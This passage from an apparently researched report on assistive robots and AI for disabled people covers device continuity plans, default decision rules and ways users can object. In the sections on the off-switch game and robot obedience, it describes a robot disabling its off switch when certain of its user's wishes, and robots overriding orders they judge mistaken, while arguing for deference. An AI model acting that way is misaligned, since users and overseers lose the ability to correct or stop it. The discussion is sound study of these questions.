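Reading post is mostly a low-risk task. If the user also reads medicine labels with the same app, that is a separate task and gets its own row.

The table's weakness is that it covers only one failure at a time. Jang and colleagues note that a powered wheelchair user's independence depends on electricity and maintenance as well as the chair. In a study of people who use electronic assistive technology at home, Griffith University reports that power cuts and internet failures can be serious problems. In the example, a power cut might stop both the transfer aid and the router. Losing her phone would be worse, because it reads her letters and she also uses it to call the neighbour. The assessor should fill in the table again for a power cut, and once more for a phone dropped out of her reach.

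### What users say about reliance and waiting

One participant in *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* (Sørensen, Johannesen et al., 2025) said they tended to drop their phone and would like a robot to pick it up. Most of the nine participants could not retrieve dropped things themselves. For *Fluid Independence* (Shahria, Banik et al., 2026), 55 powered-wheelchair users from ten American states were interviewed for 45 minutes each, and their most common reason for asking for help was also to have dropped things picked up.

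Shahria and colleagues call each moment when a person has to ask for help an "ask-point". Of those interviewed, 87% had to ask for help with reaching for or picking up objects, 67% with preparing food, 62% with personal hygiene, 53% with opening doors, 40% with dressing and 33% with transfers. They argue that removing even one or two frequent ask-points disproportionately increases a person's autonomy. This is a reason to count how often a task occurs as well as how much harm its failure would do. A dropped phone or a closed door does little harm on most days, but a person who has that problem ten times a day spends much of the day waiting for help.

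The people in these interviews had between one and 24 hours of help a day, 8.7 on average. Only three had a Jaco robot arm, and they described it as transformative. One said that before the arm it had been very hard to be alone at any time, and "now I can be left alone for several hours". But once an arm lets someone stay alone for hours, that person is likely to be alone when it breaks. Helpers' hours also shift to fit the machine, so an assessment made before delivery soon understates how much the person depends on it. The assessor should redo the assessment once the household has settled into a routine.

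Shahria and colleagues also recommend testing devices during morning and evening routines, when people need the most help. This suggests that people need less help between 9:00 and 16:00.

Sørensen and colleagues studied nine wheelchair users in Norway, aged 27 to 78, who had not yet lived with a robot. Each spent a session with EVE, a humanoid robot, in a hospital room set up as an apartment. EVE fetched them a drink the way they had asked and did other small jobs. A hidden operator controlled it, which the participants learned only at the end. Seven thought such a robot would give them more freedom, because they could do what they wanted without waiting for an assistant, a nurse or a relative. Two said they would feel safer having it around when no human helper was there.

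Most saw the robot as a way to cover gaps in human care. One man's assistants are often out driving his children or shopping, and in summer he has to drink a lot, so he would like a robot to bring him water while they are away. Others wanted one for the weeks when a pressure ulcer or infection kept them in bed. None of those who received personal care thought it could replace their human carers completely. One woman said a robot would have helped her the year before, but her breathing had since got worse and she could now be without a person only for very short periods.

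These participants liked technology and met the robot only once, so their optimism is weak evidence of how they would feel after a month of breakdowns. There is stronger evidence that people need cover when human assistants are unavailable. One person who had signed up for the test had to withdraw because their personal assistant called in sick that day. In *Care-receivers with physical disabilities’ perceptions on having humanoid assistive robots as assistants*, the participants with the most severe impairments all had personal assistants but still spent parts of the day alone. Many had applied for more hours, and the authorities had turned them down.

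Fussenegger's account shows how waiting for help can become dangerous. His smart thermostats, which few assessors would have listed as care devices, failed one winter evening, and he could not control the temperature of his home. He had to keep adjusting the windows all night until help came in the morning.

### When the maker withdraws the product

A breakdown ends when somebody repairs the machine. If the maker has withdrawn it, there may be no repair.

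Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. More than 350 people received it. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, the company began phasing it out in 2019, then nearly collapsed, and in 2022 planned to change direction. Strickland and Harris's *How an investigation gave voice to people* (2022) describes their year-long investigation into what had happened to the users. Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* reports that one user, Ross Doerr, said the company contacted none of its patients after its financial trouble in 2020. Users could no longer get upgrades or replacements for broken parts.

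The answers to the five questions are bleak for Argus II users, who have no substitute coming and cannot simply take the device off. Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business, leaving patients "in the dark"* (2022) quotes the investigation's warning that a dead implant could interfere with MRI scans and could be painful or expensive to remove. Argus II is an extreme case because the loss is so permanent, though an insulin pump that stops working can harm its user faster.

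Johnson & Johnson closed its Animas insulin pump business in 2017, when roughly 90,000 people were using the pumps. It kept supplies available for about two years and arranged for users to move to Medtronic pumps. Users still had to learn a new pump, and some also had to change glucose sensors, but they had time to switch.

People who build their own automated insulin systems link a commercial sensor and pump to free software. Early versions of that software needed old Medtronic pumps that would accept commands from another device. The company had stopped selling them, so a user whose pump failed had to find a second-hand one. *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* (Cleal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed what 383 such users in 29 countries wrote about their systems. The users reported better glucose control, sleep and quality of life, but said that components were sometimes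 difficult to get. All came from an enthusiastic online community, which was also their main source of practical help. A user without such a community would be much more exposed if their system stopped.

When a product runs on its maker's servers, the maker can switch it off in every home on the same day. Moxie was a talking robot for children that cost about $800, and some families bought it to help an autistic child practise conversation. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told owners that the company had lost its funding and the robot would soon stop working. Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from a computer at home, so families with the skill to install it could keep using the robot.

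The loss is milder when a company replaces an AI model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. It withdrew the model from ordinary accounts in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. A disabled person who used GPT-4o to read letters or draft replies still had an assistant that could do both, probably better. But they could lose familiarity with how the assistant responds. Someone with a brain injury, for example, may have spent months learning which requests get a short, plain answer, and would have to start again. This loss belongs under retraining in the table. It is a nuisance for most tasks, but more serious when the user cannot learn the new behaviour without help.

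### What a continuity plan should hold

A continuity plan is a written agreement about what happens when the machine stops, whatever the cause. The maker, the payer and the user should agree on it before delivery, while the user can still refuse the machine.

The maker should promise notice before it withdraws the product or changes how it behaves. The length of that notice should depend on the slowest step in getting a replacement. If the insurer needs four months to approve a new arm and the user needs one month to learn it, thirty days' notice is close to useless. The notice has to reach both whoever paid for the product and the user, in a form she can read or hear.

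Next, the plan should say what the machine still does without the internet or the maker's servers. Many automated insulin systems have a good fallback. When the sensor's readings stop, the pump returns to a preset background rate, which is less precise but keeps insulin flowing. A feeding arm should at least be able to move away from the user's face and park. Lights and heating should have controls within the user's reach that work when the voice assistant doesn't.

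The user should keep a copy of her settings in a form that another product or a person can use. For a pump, that means the background rates and meal ratios, and for a communication aid, the vocabulary and phrases she has built up over years. A file that only the same maker's software can open is useless after the maker closes.

Repair rights let the owner or an independent technician get parts, manuals and diagnostic codes. Colorado passed such a law for powered wheelchairs in 2022. Users already do much of the repair work themselves. *Beyond the Manual* (Mo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 YouTube videos from 194 channels in which wheelchair users and carers share what they know about repair, maintenance and adaptation. For machines that depend on software, the maker can also leave the code with a third party, who releases it if the company fails. Embodied released code after it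 had announced its closure, so owners could not have counted on the release.

Lastly, the plan should name a particular person rather than say "family will help". That person should have agreed to help, have a key, and have done the task once with the machine switched off. They must also be physically able to do it. Among people in the Newcastle study who lived at home and needed help at regular times each day, the main helper was a spouse for 34%, a child for 31% and social services for 22%. The spouse of an 85-year-old may be willing to lift them but unable to. If a public agency cut a human assistant's hours when the user got the machine, the plan should require the agency to restore those hours when the user loses it.

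### Who pays for the backup

Makers and funders will object that carers on call, spare devices and years of promised support raise the price of products that people already struggle to afford. Of the 55 people Shahria and colleagues interviewed, 42 named cost or insurers' denials as a barrier. The Jaco arm costs about $60,000, and insurance does not cover it. A small company might drop a useful product rather than guarantee it for ten years, and a company that goes bankrupt cannot provide the support it promised.

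The objection is right about the price of a plan but leaves out the burden on other people when there isn't one. If the arm breaks, somebody still has to bring the drink. *Stakeholders and Contextual Factors in the Implementation of Assistive Robotic Arms* notes that paid care can be a heavy expense for the disabled person or the funder, while unpaid care, mostly from relatives, takes a psychological toll. Without a plan, the burden falls on whoever is nearest and doesn't appear in anyone's budget.

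The assessment also reduces costs by showing which tasks need expensive cover. In the example, only the transfer from bed does. A bottle with a straw and a spare key take care of two other tasks, and the post can wait. A buyer can ask bidders to price the continuity plan separately and then compare that price with the cost of emergency care.

The risk of bankruptcy is a reason to arrange continued support early, while the company still has money to set aside and staff to hand over the code. Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, asks what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. The objection that a company may be unable to afford long-term support still has some force for implants, since a few hundred users may never bring in enough to fund decades of it. A maker that cannot fund that support can at least tell people before the operation and set aside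 enough to pay for removing the device.

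## Choosing who decides by default

A continuity plan covers the days when the machine stops working. Even when it works, it will eventually be about to do something its user doesn't want. Whoever sets up the machine has to choose in advance whose decision counts when that happens, even if they choose by keeping the factory settings.

That choice has to cover two situations. When the user has made her wishes clear, a system under default deference follows her decision unless a stated exception applies. When the system has no answer from her, because she is asleep or busy or the device did not catch what she said, its response depends on its design. An ask-first system waits for her to agree, as a feeding robot does when it waits for its user to open her mouth. A proceed-unless-stopped system goes ahead unless she objects, as an insulin pump does when it adjusts the dose overnight.

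### Marie and the glass of water

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) asked older people and their carers whether a robot should defer to its user, and reported the answers in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* They were working on ACCOMPANY, a European project developing a home robot called Care-O-bot. One role they had in mind for it was a "re-enablement coach", which encourages people to keep doing what they still can.

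The discussion centres on an invented woman, Marie, who is 78, lives alone and has ulcers on her leg. Moving about would help the ulcers heal, so several times a day her robot suggests that she walk with it to the window. She ignores it because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. When she wants a drink, she sends the robot to the kitchen, although her nurse would like her to go too and let it carry the drink back. Marie is grateful for the reminders to take her antibiotics. The reminders to put her leg up irritate her, since she hardly ever forgets, and she sometimes lowers the leg so that her cat can sit more comfortably on her lap. When the nurse asks whether she is moving around more, she says yes.

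The robot could make Marie walk by refusing to fetch the drink unless she came along. To find out whether people would accept this kind of pressure, Bedaf and colleagues held 21 focus groups with 122 people (34 in the Netherlands, 36 in the United Kingdom and 52 in France). The participants were 55 older people, 30 unpaid carers of a relative or neighbour, and 37 professionals, from care workers and nurses to managers. The three kinds of participant met separately. Their views differed little between countries.

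The older people could relate to Marie, and most wanted her to stay in charge. They acknowledged that people make decisions that are bad for their health, but most did not think this entitled a robot to overrule anyone. One French participant said of older people, "if they say 'no' it should be 'no', shouldn't it?" They found reminders useful as long as the robot didn't nag or interrupt a thrilling film. They disagreed about prompts to exercise. One participant, who had spent four months in a chair, thought the robot should be more forthright, because getting up takes a lot of persuasion when you know it will hurt. Another pointed out that the robot could not tell whether Marie was having a bad day or had a hangover.

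The unpaid carers also thought that Marie's decisions should stand, though they gave less weight to the decisions of people with cognitive impairment. Several said that trying to change people was patronising, and some doubted that it would work. Carers in one group opposed withholding the drink because Marie might be unable to get up. But some carers suggested that if a user would not cooperate, the robot could go to someone who made better use of it, which is a more serious threat to a person who depends on the robot than being refused a drink.

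The professionals agreed that clients should run their own lives and warned that forcing people causes resentment, but some could imagine programming the robot to act against its user's wishes, usually for safety. They also knew from experience that clients stop doing things for themselves once somebody is there to do them. One participant preferred agreeing on a bargain in advance, such as television until six o'clock and then a five-minute walk.

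Participants were least consistent about what users commit to when they agree to have the robot. Older people who wanted the user in control also said that someone who had accepted the robot should cooperate with it, and asked what the point of having it was otherwise. But Marie could agree to have the robot in January without agreeing to every walk it suggests in April. People also accept medical treatment and later stop it. Her earlier agreement is a good reason for the robot to offer the walk, but it is a poor reason to withhold water if she declines.

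Some professionals cited safety as a reason to overrule the user, but some older people in Birmingham feared that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch drinks. A refusal meant to protect her leg could therefore harm her in another way. Bedaf and colleagues concluded that the robot would have to give in eventually, in which case Marie would presumably learn to wait until it did.

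The exception for cognitive impairment has the weakest basis, because the study excluded older people with cognitive decline, and carers and professionals spoke about them instead. Marie's case doesn't settle what to do when someone's capacity to decide is in real doubt, which is a separate problem.

Participants discussed a story, and what they said about Marie may differ from what they would do in her place. They partly selected themselves, 79% were women, and in some groups dominant speakers kept others from being heard. Different facilitators ran the sessions, and not every topic came up in each one. The study provides a good range of reasons, but we can't estimate from it what share of older people hold each view.

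Bedaf and colleagues concluded that potential users may value autonomy more than "independence", by which they meant the ability to do things for oneself. They worried that a robot that always obeys could weaken that ability. The independent living movement defines independence differently, and would say Marie is already independent when she decides who fetches the water. The risk to her strength is still real, and her nurse should tell her about it. It is also a reason to offer the walk again, at a better time or with something for the pain.

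### What people prefer when they use robots

Other researchers have had people operate robots with more or less automation and asked how they felt about it. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues reported a 2010 study in which ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm in weekly sessions over three weeks. They randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm reached for it and grasped it. The other group manually controlled every movement and rotation of the gripper.

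The automatic arm was faster and needed fewer commands, but average satisfaction was higher in the manual group, at 2.19 compared with 2.00 in the automatic group on a scale from −3 to +3. In interviews, users said they could benefit from the automation but were satisfied with being in charge when they steered the arm themselves.

That gap is small, and with ten people it could easily be chance. The automatic group even scored higher on the self-esteem part of the scale. The more useful finding for designers is that people in the automatic group were much less satisfied if their arm performed worse, whereas satisfaction in the manual group hardly varied with performance. People seem to forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's, so automatic control should be the default only if it works well.

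*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a study of robot-assisted feeding, found no clear preference for more automation. Ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from a robot's fork in a laboratory. In one version they chose how the fork speared each piece, how it presented the piece, and when. In others the robot took over one of these choices. Eight more people judged the versions from videos. No difference between versions was statistically significant, but people with more severe impairments gave the robot significantly higher ratings on questions about control and effort.

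Feeding robots have improved since 2020, so this study's technology is now mostly of historical interest, but what its participants wanted to control is still worth knowing. One man already had a robot arm without any automation, and he said it would take him about 45 minutes to get a single piece of fruit to his mouth with it. The study's trials averaged a minute and a half. Another participant, who had a very high spinal injury, disliked being consulted step by step and wanted to give one command and leave the rest to the robot, but said "what I do want to control is the speed".

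Two studies from 2025 measured the sense of agency, which is a person's feeling of controlling what happens. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm with a joystick while software steered towards the same object. The arm's direction was a weighted mix of the two:

direction = α × software's command + (1 − α) × user's command

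The setting α determines how much the software steers, from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the software sets the direction. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. But at some high settings, the path was close to the shortest possible and people still rated their control above the midpoint of the scale.

Collier and colleagues then gave participants a dial to set α for themselves. It started at 0.5, and in just over half of the 192 trials the average setting was at or near that value. In two thirds of the trials, participants didn't move the dial after the trial began. Perhaps they liked an even split, or perhaps the dial was one more thing to attend to. Either way, a manufacturer shouldn't assume that users will correct a poor default just because they can. The study recruited participants from the general population, and people with disabilities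 may experience agency differently.

The other study, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), examined whether it matters who set up the robot. It surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34, who read about four versions of the same household robot. On a five-point scale, the survey's statistical model predicts an agency score of 3.4 for a robot the user steers, 2.5 for one that acts by itself after the user has taught it, and 1.5 for one that acts by itself on the manufacturer's program. For a robot steered remotely by a hired operator, it predicts about 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator. Having somebody else in control lowered the sense of agency more than automation did.

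Respondents were happy to let a robot water the plants or fetch the mail by itself, but they overwhelmingly wanted to steer it themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicines after an operation. They were young, mostly well educated and presumably able to fetch the medicines themselves, and they were imagining robots they had never used. The feeding study suggests that someone who finds steering exhausting may choose differently. Still, the result about programming applies directly to a care protocol. A robot that follows a schedule its user wrote can act all day without being asked and leave her more in control than one that follows a therapist's schedule and asks permission each time.

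### Choosing the goal and steering the motion

Many of these results make more sense if designers treat the goal and the motion as separate decisions. The goal is what should happen, such as a sip of tea now, and the motion is how the arm brings the cup to the user's mouth. A user can keep full authority over the goal while software does nearly all the steering.

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson et al., 2026) reports a twelve-day test of a system of this kind in the home of a man with complete quadriplegia. Sleeves on his forearms picked up faint electrical signals from muscles he can no longer visibly move, and software translated them into commands for a wheeled robot. Because steering a robot this way is laborious, he could name an object aloud and the robot would find it and line itself up, leaving him to guide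 the grasp. Software also helped the robot drive between rooms and avoid collisions. He used it to drink, open doors, wipe surfaces, and position a tablet so that he could photograph an aquarium. Because he chose the goals, he could take that photograph even though a designer probably wouldn't have listed it as a care task.

The division is less neat close to the body, where the user also cares about the motion itself. A spoon that arrives too fast is unpleasant even if it holds the right food. The user should therefore keep control of speed, distance and timing, even when she doesn't want to steer. In *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of wearable robotic arms with 18 participants, people were willing to let the robotic hand act fairly freely but were more careful about the upper arm, which moves the whole limb. Eight accepted that the upper arm could reposition itself to help the hand if a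 clear sound or movement announced it first.

Users can also control timing without giving commands. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analyses what people said about two feeding robots that respond to ordinary behaviour. One uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movements, and holds the fork back until the person seems ready. Seventeen people tried it, two of whom had motor impairments. Eleven of the 15 relevant comments about it described feeling in control because the robot responded to the user. One participant with an impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal." The other robot slows down or keeps more distance when the user's face suggests discomfort.

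This works like an ask-first system without the tiresome questions, which is attractive to people who want to talk while they eat. But the robot sometimes failed to notice that a person was still chewing, so that person had to keep an eye on it. Gupta and colleagues define the sense of control as the user's perception that her behaviour meaningfully influences the robot. A user can have that perception and still be unable to stop the fork when the sensors misread her, so she also needs an explicit way to say no.

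### When it pays to defer

The preference studies show what people like. AI theorists have studied when a machine whose only goal is to benefit its user should leave the decision to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model of a person and a robot that tries to do what is best for her but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

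Suppose the robot is a powered bed that could turn its user slightly onto her other side. Turning her has a 0.6 probability of easing her hip, which is worth +10 to her, and otherwise causes a painful spasm, worth −20. Only she can tell which will happen. If the bed turns her without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it does nothing, the result is 0. If it asks and she always answers correctly, it turns her only when turning helps, and the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

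The same logic holds in general. When the person judges perfectly, letting her decide is never worse for her than acting without her, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan would turn out good or bad. Her "no" is valuable because it gives the robot information it lacks. A robot that is certain it knows what she wants learns nothing from her answer, and if it also thinks she might make a mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch.

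Asking the bed's user can still be worthwhile even if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she judged wrongly one time in five, asking her would be worth 3.2, compared with 0 or −2 for not asking. Never asking would be better only if she were wrong more than about 43% of the time. But if the bed estimates a 0.95 probability that turning will help, turning without asking yields 8.5, while asking the same user yields 7.4. The case for deferring therefore depends on how uncertain the machine is as well as how well the user judges. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

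Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability". Her disability may make her slow to answer, but slowness is not evidence of poor judgement. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible about what its user wants, because it then could not choose anything useful to propose.

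For care systems, the theory strongly supports deferring to the user about pain, taste, tiredness and the plan for the day, since she knows far more about these than any sensor can detect. It gives less support for deferring to her where the machine measures something she cannot feel, such as a slow fall in blood glucose. The theory also considers only how things turn out for her. The working rules drawn from independent living give her the decision partly because it is her life, so they would protect her choice even where the software could predict which option would turn out better.

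### What to do with silence

In the off-switch game, the person's answer always reaches the machine. In daily care, a device may not detect an answer from a user with slurred speech or an unreliable switch. Designers then have to decide what the bed does when it receives no answer. An ask-first bed stays still, while a proceed-unless-stopped bed moves.

Suppose she again judges correctly, but her answer gets through only half the time. Under ask-first, the bed turns only if turning would help and her yes gets through, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the average result is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Under proceed-unless-stopped, every helpful turn happens, which adds 0.6 × 10 = 6. A harmful turn happens whenever her no is lost, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which subtracts 0.2 × 20 = 4. The average result is 2, so ask-first is better.

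That calculation assumes that staying still does her no harm. If she has been lying on one side for hours and her skin is starting to suffer, the harm might be 5 each time the bed stays still. The ask-first bed stays still 70% of the time, which subtracts 3.5 and leaves −0.5. The proceed-unless-stopped bed stays still only when a no gets through, 20% of the time, which subtracts 1 and leaves 1. Proceeding unless stopped is now the better default, although neither the bed nor her wishes have changed.

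| Default | Her answer gets through | Inaction costs nothing | Inaction costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | Half the time | 3 | −0.5 |
| Proceed-unless-stopped | Half the time | 2 | 1 |
| Ask-first | Nine times in ten | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Proceed-unless-stopped | Nine times in ten | 5.2 | 3.4 |

The two beds act differently only when her answer is lost, so the choice between them depends on whether turning without her answer is better than doing nothing. Turning without it is worth −2 on average. That is worse than doing nothing if doing nothing is worth 0, and better if doing nothing is worth −5. The two options are equally good when doing nothing is also worth −2, however often her answers get through.

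A more reliable channel improves both defaults, because more of her yeses reach the ask-first bed and more of her noes reach the proceed-unless-stopped bed. The choice of default also matters less, since there are fewer silences to interpret. When nine in ten of her answers get through, the two beds are within 0.3 of each other in both columns. Spending money on a better switch or microphone can therefore do more good than a long debate about the default.

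Real cases are more complicated than the example, which treats a lost yes and a lost no as equally likely. A user in pain may speak less clearly than one who is comfortable, and if noes are lost more often, proceed-unless-stopped becomes more dangerous. Asking also burdens the user, who would soon find it unbearable to be woken every hour for permission. Few people can put a number on how bad a spasm is, but a nurse and a user can still work out which mistake would be worse by asking what would happen if the bed acted against the user's wishes or waited when the user wanted it to act.

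The bed should not start turning her at night just because a manufacturer's estimate supports it. She can choose that setting herself during the day, when she is awake and can easily say no. Her agreement then applies when she doesn't respond at night, and she can withdraw it.

### Orders that look like mistakes

A capable system might go further and disregard orders it considers mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when this helps. A robot that obeys every order to the letter can never do better than its owner's own decisions. The paper's robot instead treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever best fits its estimate. If its model of the person is right, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better if the person sometimes errs.

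The robot's model must be right. In the simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Including irrelevant things did much less damage. That robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the purely obedient one.

Marie's cat shows how this could happen in a home. If the robot's model of her covers only healing, warmth and comfort, her order to take the footstool away will look like a mistake every time she gives it, and the robot will have grounds to leave the stool where it is. The order makes sense once the model includes the cat. No manufacturer can list every such reason in advance, and disabled people's reasons are especially likely to be missing if nobody consulted them during design.

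Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, while the software fits its model to each order separately and checks whether the model could have produced it. If it often could not, the person probably cares about something the model leaves out, and the robot should go on obeying. The same check would suit a care robot. If a user gave a run of puzzling orders, the robot's makers could suspect a gap in the software before they suspected that the user was confused.

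Their evidence comes from simulated people with randomly generated preferences, so the numbers would not apply to a household, but the general advice is sound. They expect that robots will eventually judge well which orders to follow, and recommend that designers "err on the side of obedience" until then. AI models have become far more capable since 2017 and can infer much more from what a person says, but they still have no information about the cat unless someone mentions it or it happens to come into view.

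### Defaults for five kinds of decision

A single default for everything a robot does would often be wrong, because the same robot may hand over a tissue, wipe a face and carry a hot pan past a child. The table below gives a starting point for each kind of decision. Its entries are judgements based on the arguments above, and no trial has compared them with the alternatives.

The default for bodily contact should be to ask first, because a wrong move can hurt and because touching someone without permission wrongs them even when it does no harm. Mistakes about heating or light usually do little harm and are easy to reverse, so constant questions would be worse than an occasional wrong guess. For daily routines, the right default depends mostly on who wrote the schedule. For health risks, the harm that waiting can cause varies so much between tasks that someone has to weigh it for each one.

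Risk to others differs from the other exceptions because the argument for deferring to the user assumes that she bears the result. Her yes is strong evidence of what she wants, but it doesn't show that the child beside the stove is safe. This exception should cover only real danger to another person. If it also covered a carer's inconvenience or a relative's disapproval, almost any decision could fall under it.

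People tend to leave default settings unchanged, so the installer should go through the table with the user on the first day and again after a few weeks of use.

| Kind of decision | When the user has said nothing | When the user has answered | What could change the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily contact (feeding, wiping, turning in bed) | Ask-first; a signal she has chosen, such as opening her mouth, counts as yes | Follow her answer, and stop as soon as she withdraws it | She has agreed to contact at set times, such as turning at night; the machine still gives a cue before it moves |
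| Comfort (heat, light, noise) | Proceed-unless-stopped, within a range she has set | Follow her answer and keep to it until she changes it | She cannot feel the effect, such as heat on numb skin; treat it as a health risk |
| Routine (getting up, meals, exercise) | Follow the schedule she chose; offer anything new and wait for a yes | Follow her answer | She has asked for firmer prompts, or for fewer |
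| Health risk to self (medicines, insulin, risky food) | Ask-first, unless waiting is more dangerous than acting and she has agreed to automatic action | Give any warning she needs, then follow her decision | A specific limit that she knew about beforehand, with a reason for it |
| Risk to others (hot liquids near a child, driving a wheelchair in a crowd) | Take the course that is safest for them, usually pausing | Her yes is not enough while the danger lasts; explain the pause and offer another way | The other person moves away, or is an adult who knows the risk and accepts it |

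## Giving the user a way to object that works

Following the user's answer is a good rule only if the machine receives that answer. Suppose a feeding robot is bringing a woman a spoonful of soup that she doesn't want. She has to notice what is on the spoon and give a signal, and the software has to recognise that signal as a no. She then needs to see, hear or feel that the arm has stopped. If she never wants that soup again, her refusal also has to apply to later meals.

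Her objection fails if any one of these five steps fails. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, her objection would succeed 59% of the time. She can repeat it if she has time, but she has very little when a spoon is moving towards her face.

People with different impairments get stuck at different points, and many people have several of the impairments in this table.

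| Step | Impaired movement | Impaired speech | Impaired sight | Impaired memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She cannot turn to see what the arm is doing beside her | She cannot ask what the machine is about to do | The app misreads a label and the result sounds plausible | He does not remember that he has already eaten |
| Signalling | The switch has slipped out of reach | The device responds only to spoken commands | The stop button is a picture on a flat screen | He forgets which gesture means stop |
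| Being understood | A tremor presses the switch twice | The software takes a slurred "no" for "now" | She rejects "that one", but the camera is pointing at something else | He answers a question that the robot asked a minute ago |
| Seeing the effect | The arm stops outside her field of view | She cannot ask whether the machine is off | Only a red light shows that it has stopped | He forgets that he stopped it and thinks it is broken |
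| Making the change last | The settings menu takes hundreds of switch presses | The helpline takes only phone calls | The settings page does not work with a screen reader | He objects every day, and nobody connects the objections |

### Noticing a mistake you cannot see

A stop button doesn't help a user who doesn't know that something is wrong. In 2025 the American Foundation for the Blind published predictions from 32 experts on AI and disability, who warned that AI picture descriptions could contain mistakes users would not notice.

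Blind people had been dealing with AI errors for years. In the autumn of 2023, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 of them for *Misfitting With AI* about the phone apps they used to read text and identify objects. All 26 used Seeing AI, an older kind of app, and only seven used one based on a large language model. Many of the specific errors are therefore out of date, but the users' ways of checking for errors are still useful.

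Most participants had learned what to trust by trying the apps where a mistake would not matter. One photographed the shelves of a familiar bar, and the app listed brands that the bar did not sell. Others used touch and hearing. An app told one participant that a packet was possibly an ice pop, but it felt like three corn cobs under cellophane, which is what it was. Another could tell a can of beans from a can of tomatoes by shaking it. Participants took important questions to a sighted person they trusted and small ones to whoever was nearby, such as a driver who could confirm the colour of a shirt.

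Some participants also tried a second app, but this did not always settle the matter. One person photographed a room with two apps and could not tell whether an object in it was a clock or a hat, though the disagreement was at least a warning. Seeing AI made a more dangerous error when it read "10/01" on a work form as a deadline of October 1 instead of January 10, because nothing about the answer sounded wrong. The participants wanted to challenge and correct results directly. They disagreed about whether the app should state how confident it was, because some would use the rating to discard bad results quickly and others thought it would slow them down.

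In *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) examine how often such errors do harm, using the 2025 survey of American adults behind the American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026). Of 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions, 21% said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Heavier use may explain part of the gap, since about half of the blind and low-vision group used descriptions every day, compared with 9% of the sighted group. The 21% could also be too low, because people can't report mistakes they never discovered.

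One respondent asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medicine. The tool answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", which was absurd enough to catch. If it had given the wrong number of applications a day, the respondent would probably have followed it.

That person now checks with a human. This is sensible, but someone who has to show every bank letter to a neighbour loses the privacy that made the app attractive. Among people who used AI descriptions, 60% said they would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive material if the tool did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled users said they would if it shared the images with a technology company.

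App makers can reduce the need for a neighbour's help. On request, the app should read out the exact characters on the page before it interprets them, which would have exposed the "10/01" problem. It should also say when part of the label is outside the photograph or out of focus. For medicines, a barcode or the pharmacy's record gives a second source that does not depend on the same picture. These aids may matter more as descriptions become more accurate, because people who rarely encounter errors tend to stop looking for them.

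A machine that moves can more easily help people notice its choices, because it can announce the next action in time for the user to object. A feeding robot, for instance, can say "soup, left bowl" before the spoon leaves the table.

### Buttons, eyes, heads and voices

Once the user has noticed a problem, a mechanical switch is the simplest way for her to object. It does the same thing every time, and she can feel it click. But a switch that lay under her finger at breakfast may be out of reach after she has slid down in her chair, so the installer should test it in every posture she uses. The switch should also have only one function, because if a second press restarts the arm, a frightened user who presses twice will set it moving again.

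People who cannot work a switch can often still move their eyes. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) tested a design in which the user looks at an object through eye-tracking glasses and a robot arm carries out a matching task, such as pouring a drink when the user looks at the bottle. An experimenter was actually controlling the robot. The researchers showed a video of the system to 14 people with severe motor disabilities, nine relatives or friends and 11 medical professionals. Half of these 34 people thought that they, or the person they cared for, could use it, three thought not, and the rest did not answer. Another 24 people, none with motor impairments, used the system in a laboratory.

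Gaze is an awkward signal because people look at many things they don't want. Designers usually make the robot wait until the user has looked at an object for a set time. A short wait lets a stray glance start the robot, but a long one misses real choices. With a wait of half a second, the system would have detected about 70% of the choices in the laboratory, including 92% for a cup but only 38% for a piece of food close to the participant. People tended to look down at the food without moving their heads, and the glasses track the eyes less accurately at the edge of their range.

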